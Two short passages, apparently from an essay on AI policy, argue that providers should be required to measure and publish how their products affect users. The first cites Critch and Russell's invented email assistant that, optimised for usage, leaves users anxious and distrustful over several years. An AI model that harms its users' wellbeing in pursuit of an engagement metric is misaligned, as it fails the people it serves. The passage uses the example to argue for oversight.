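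A company can hold the records without knowing the outcome. It can see that a man has stopped writing about his sister, but it would have to ask him whether they have made up or stopped speaking. Critch and Russell make this point with an invented email assistant that makes its users anxious and distrustful over several years. Its creators measure only how much people use the product, and later wish they had regularly asked users how they were feeling about their email.

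A company can hurt itself by investigating whether its model causes harm. If it finds harm, it can no longer plead ignorance, and the findings could be used against it in court, while a rival that never investigated looks innocent. Requiring every large provider to ask the same questions and publish the answers would remove the incentive to avoid asking, which appeals to conscience won't do, because no provider could then gain by not knowing. Each developer would have to measure its users' outcomes and test other defaults, and elected governments would decide how much change in a town is too much.
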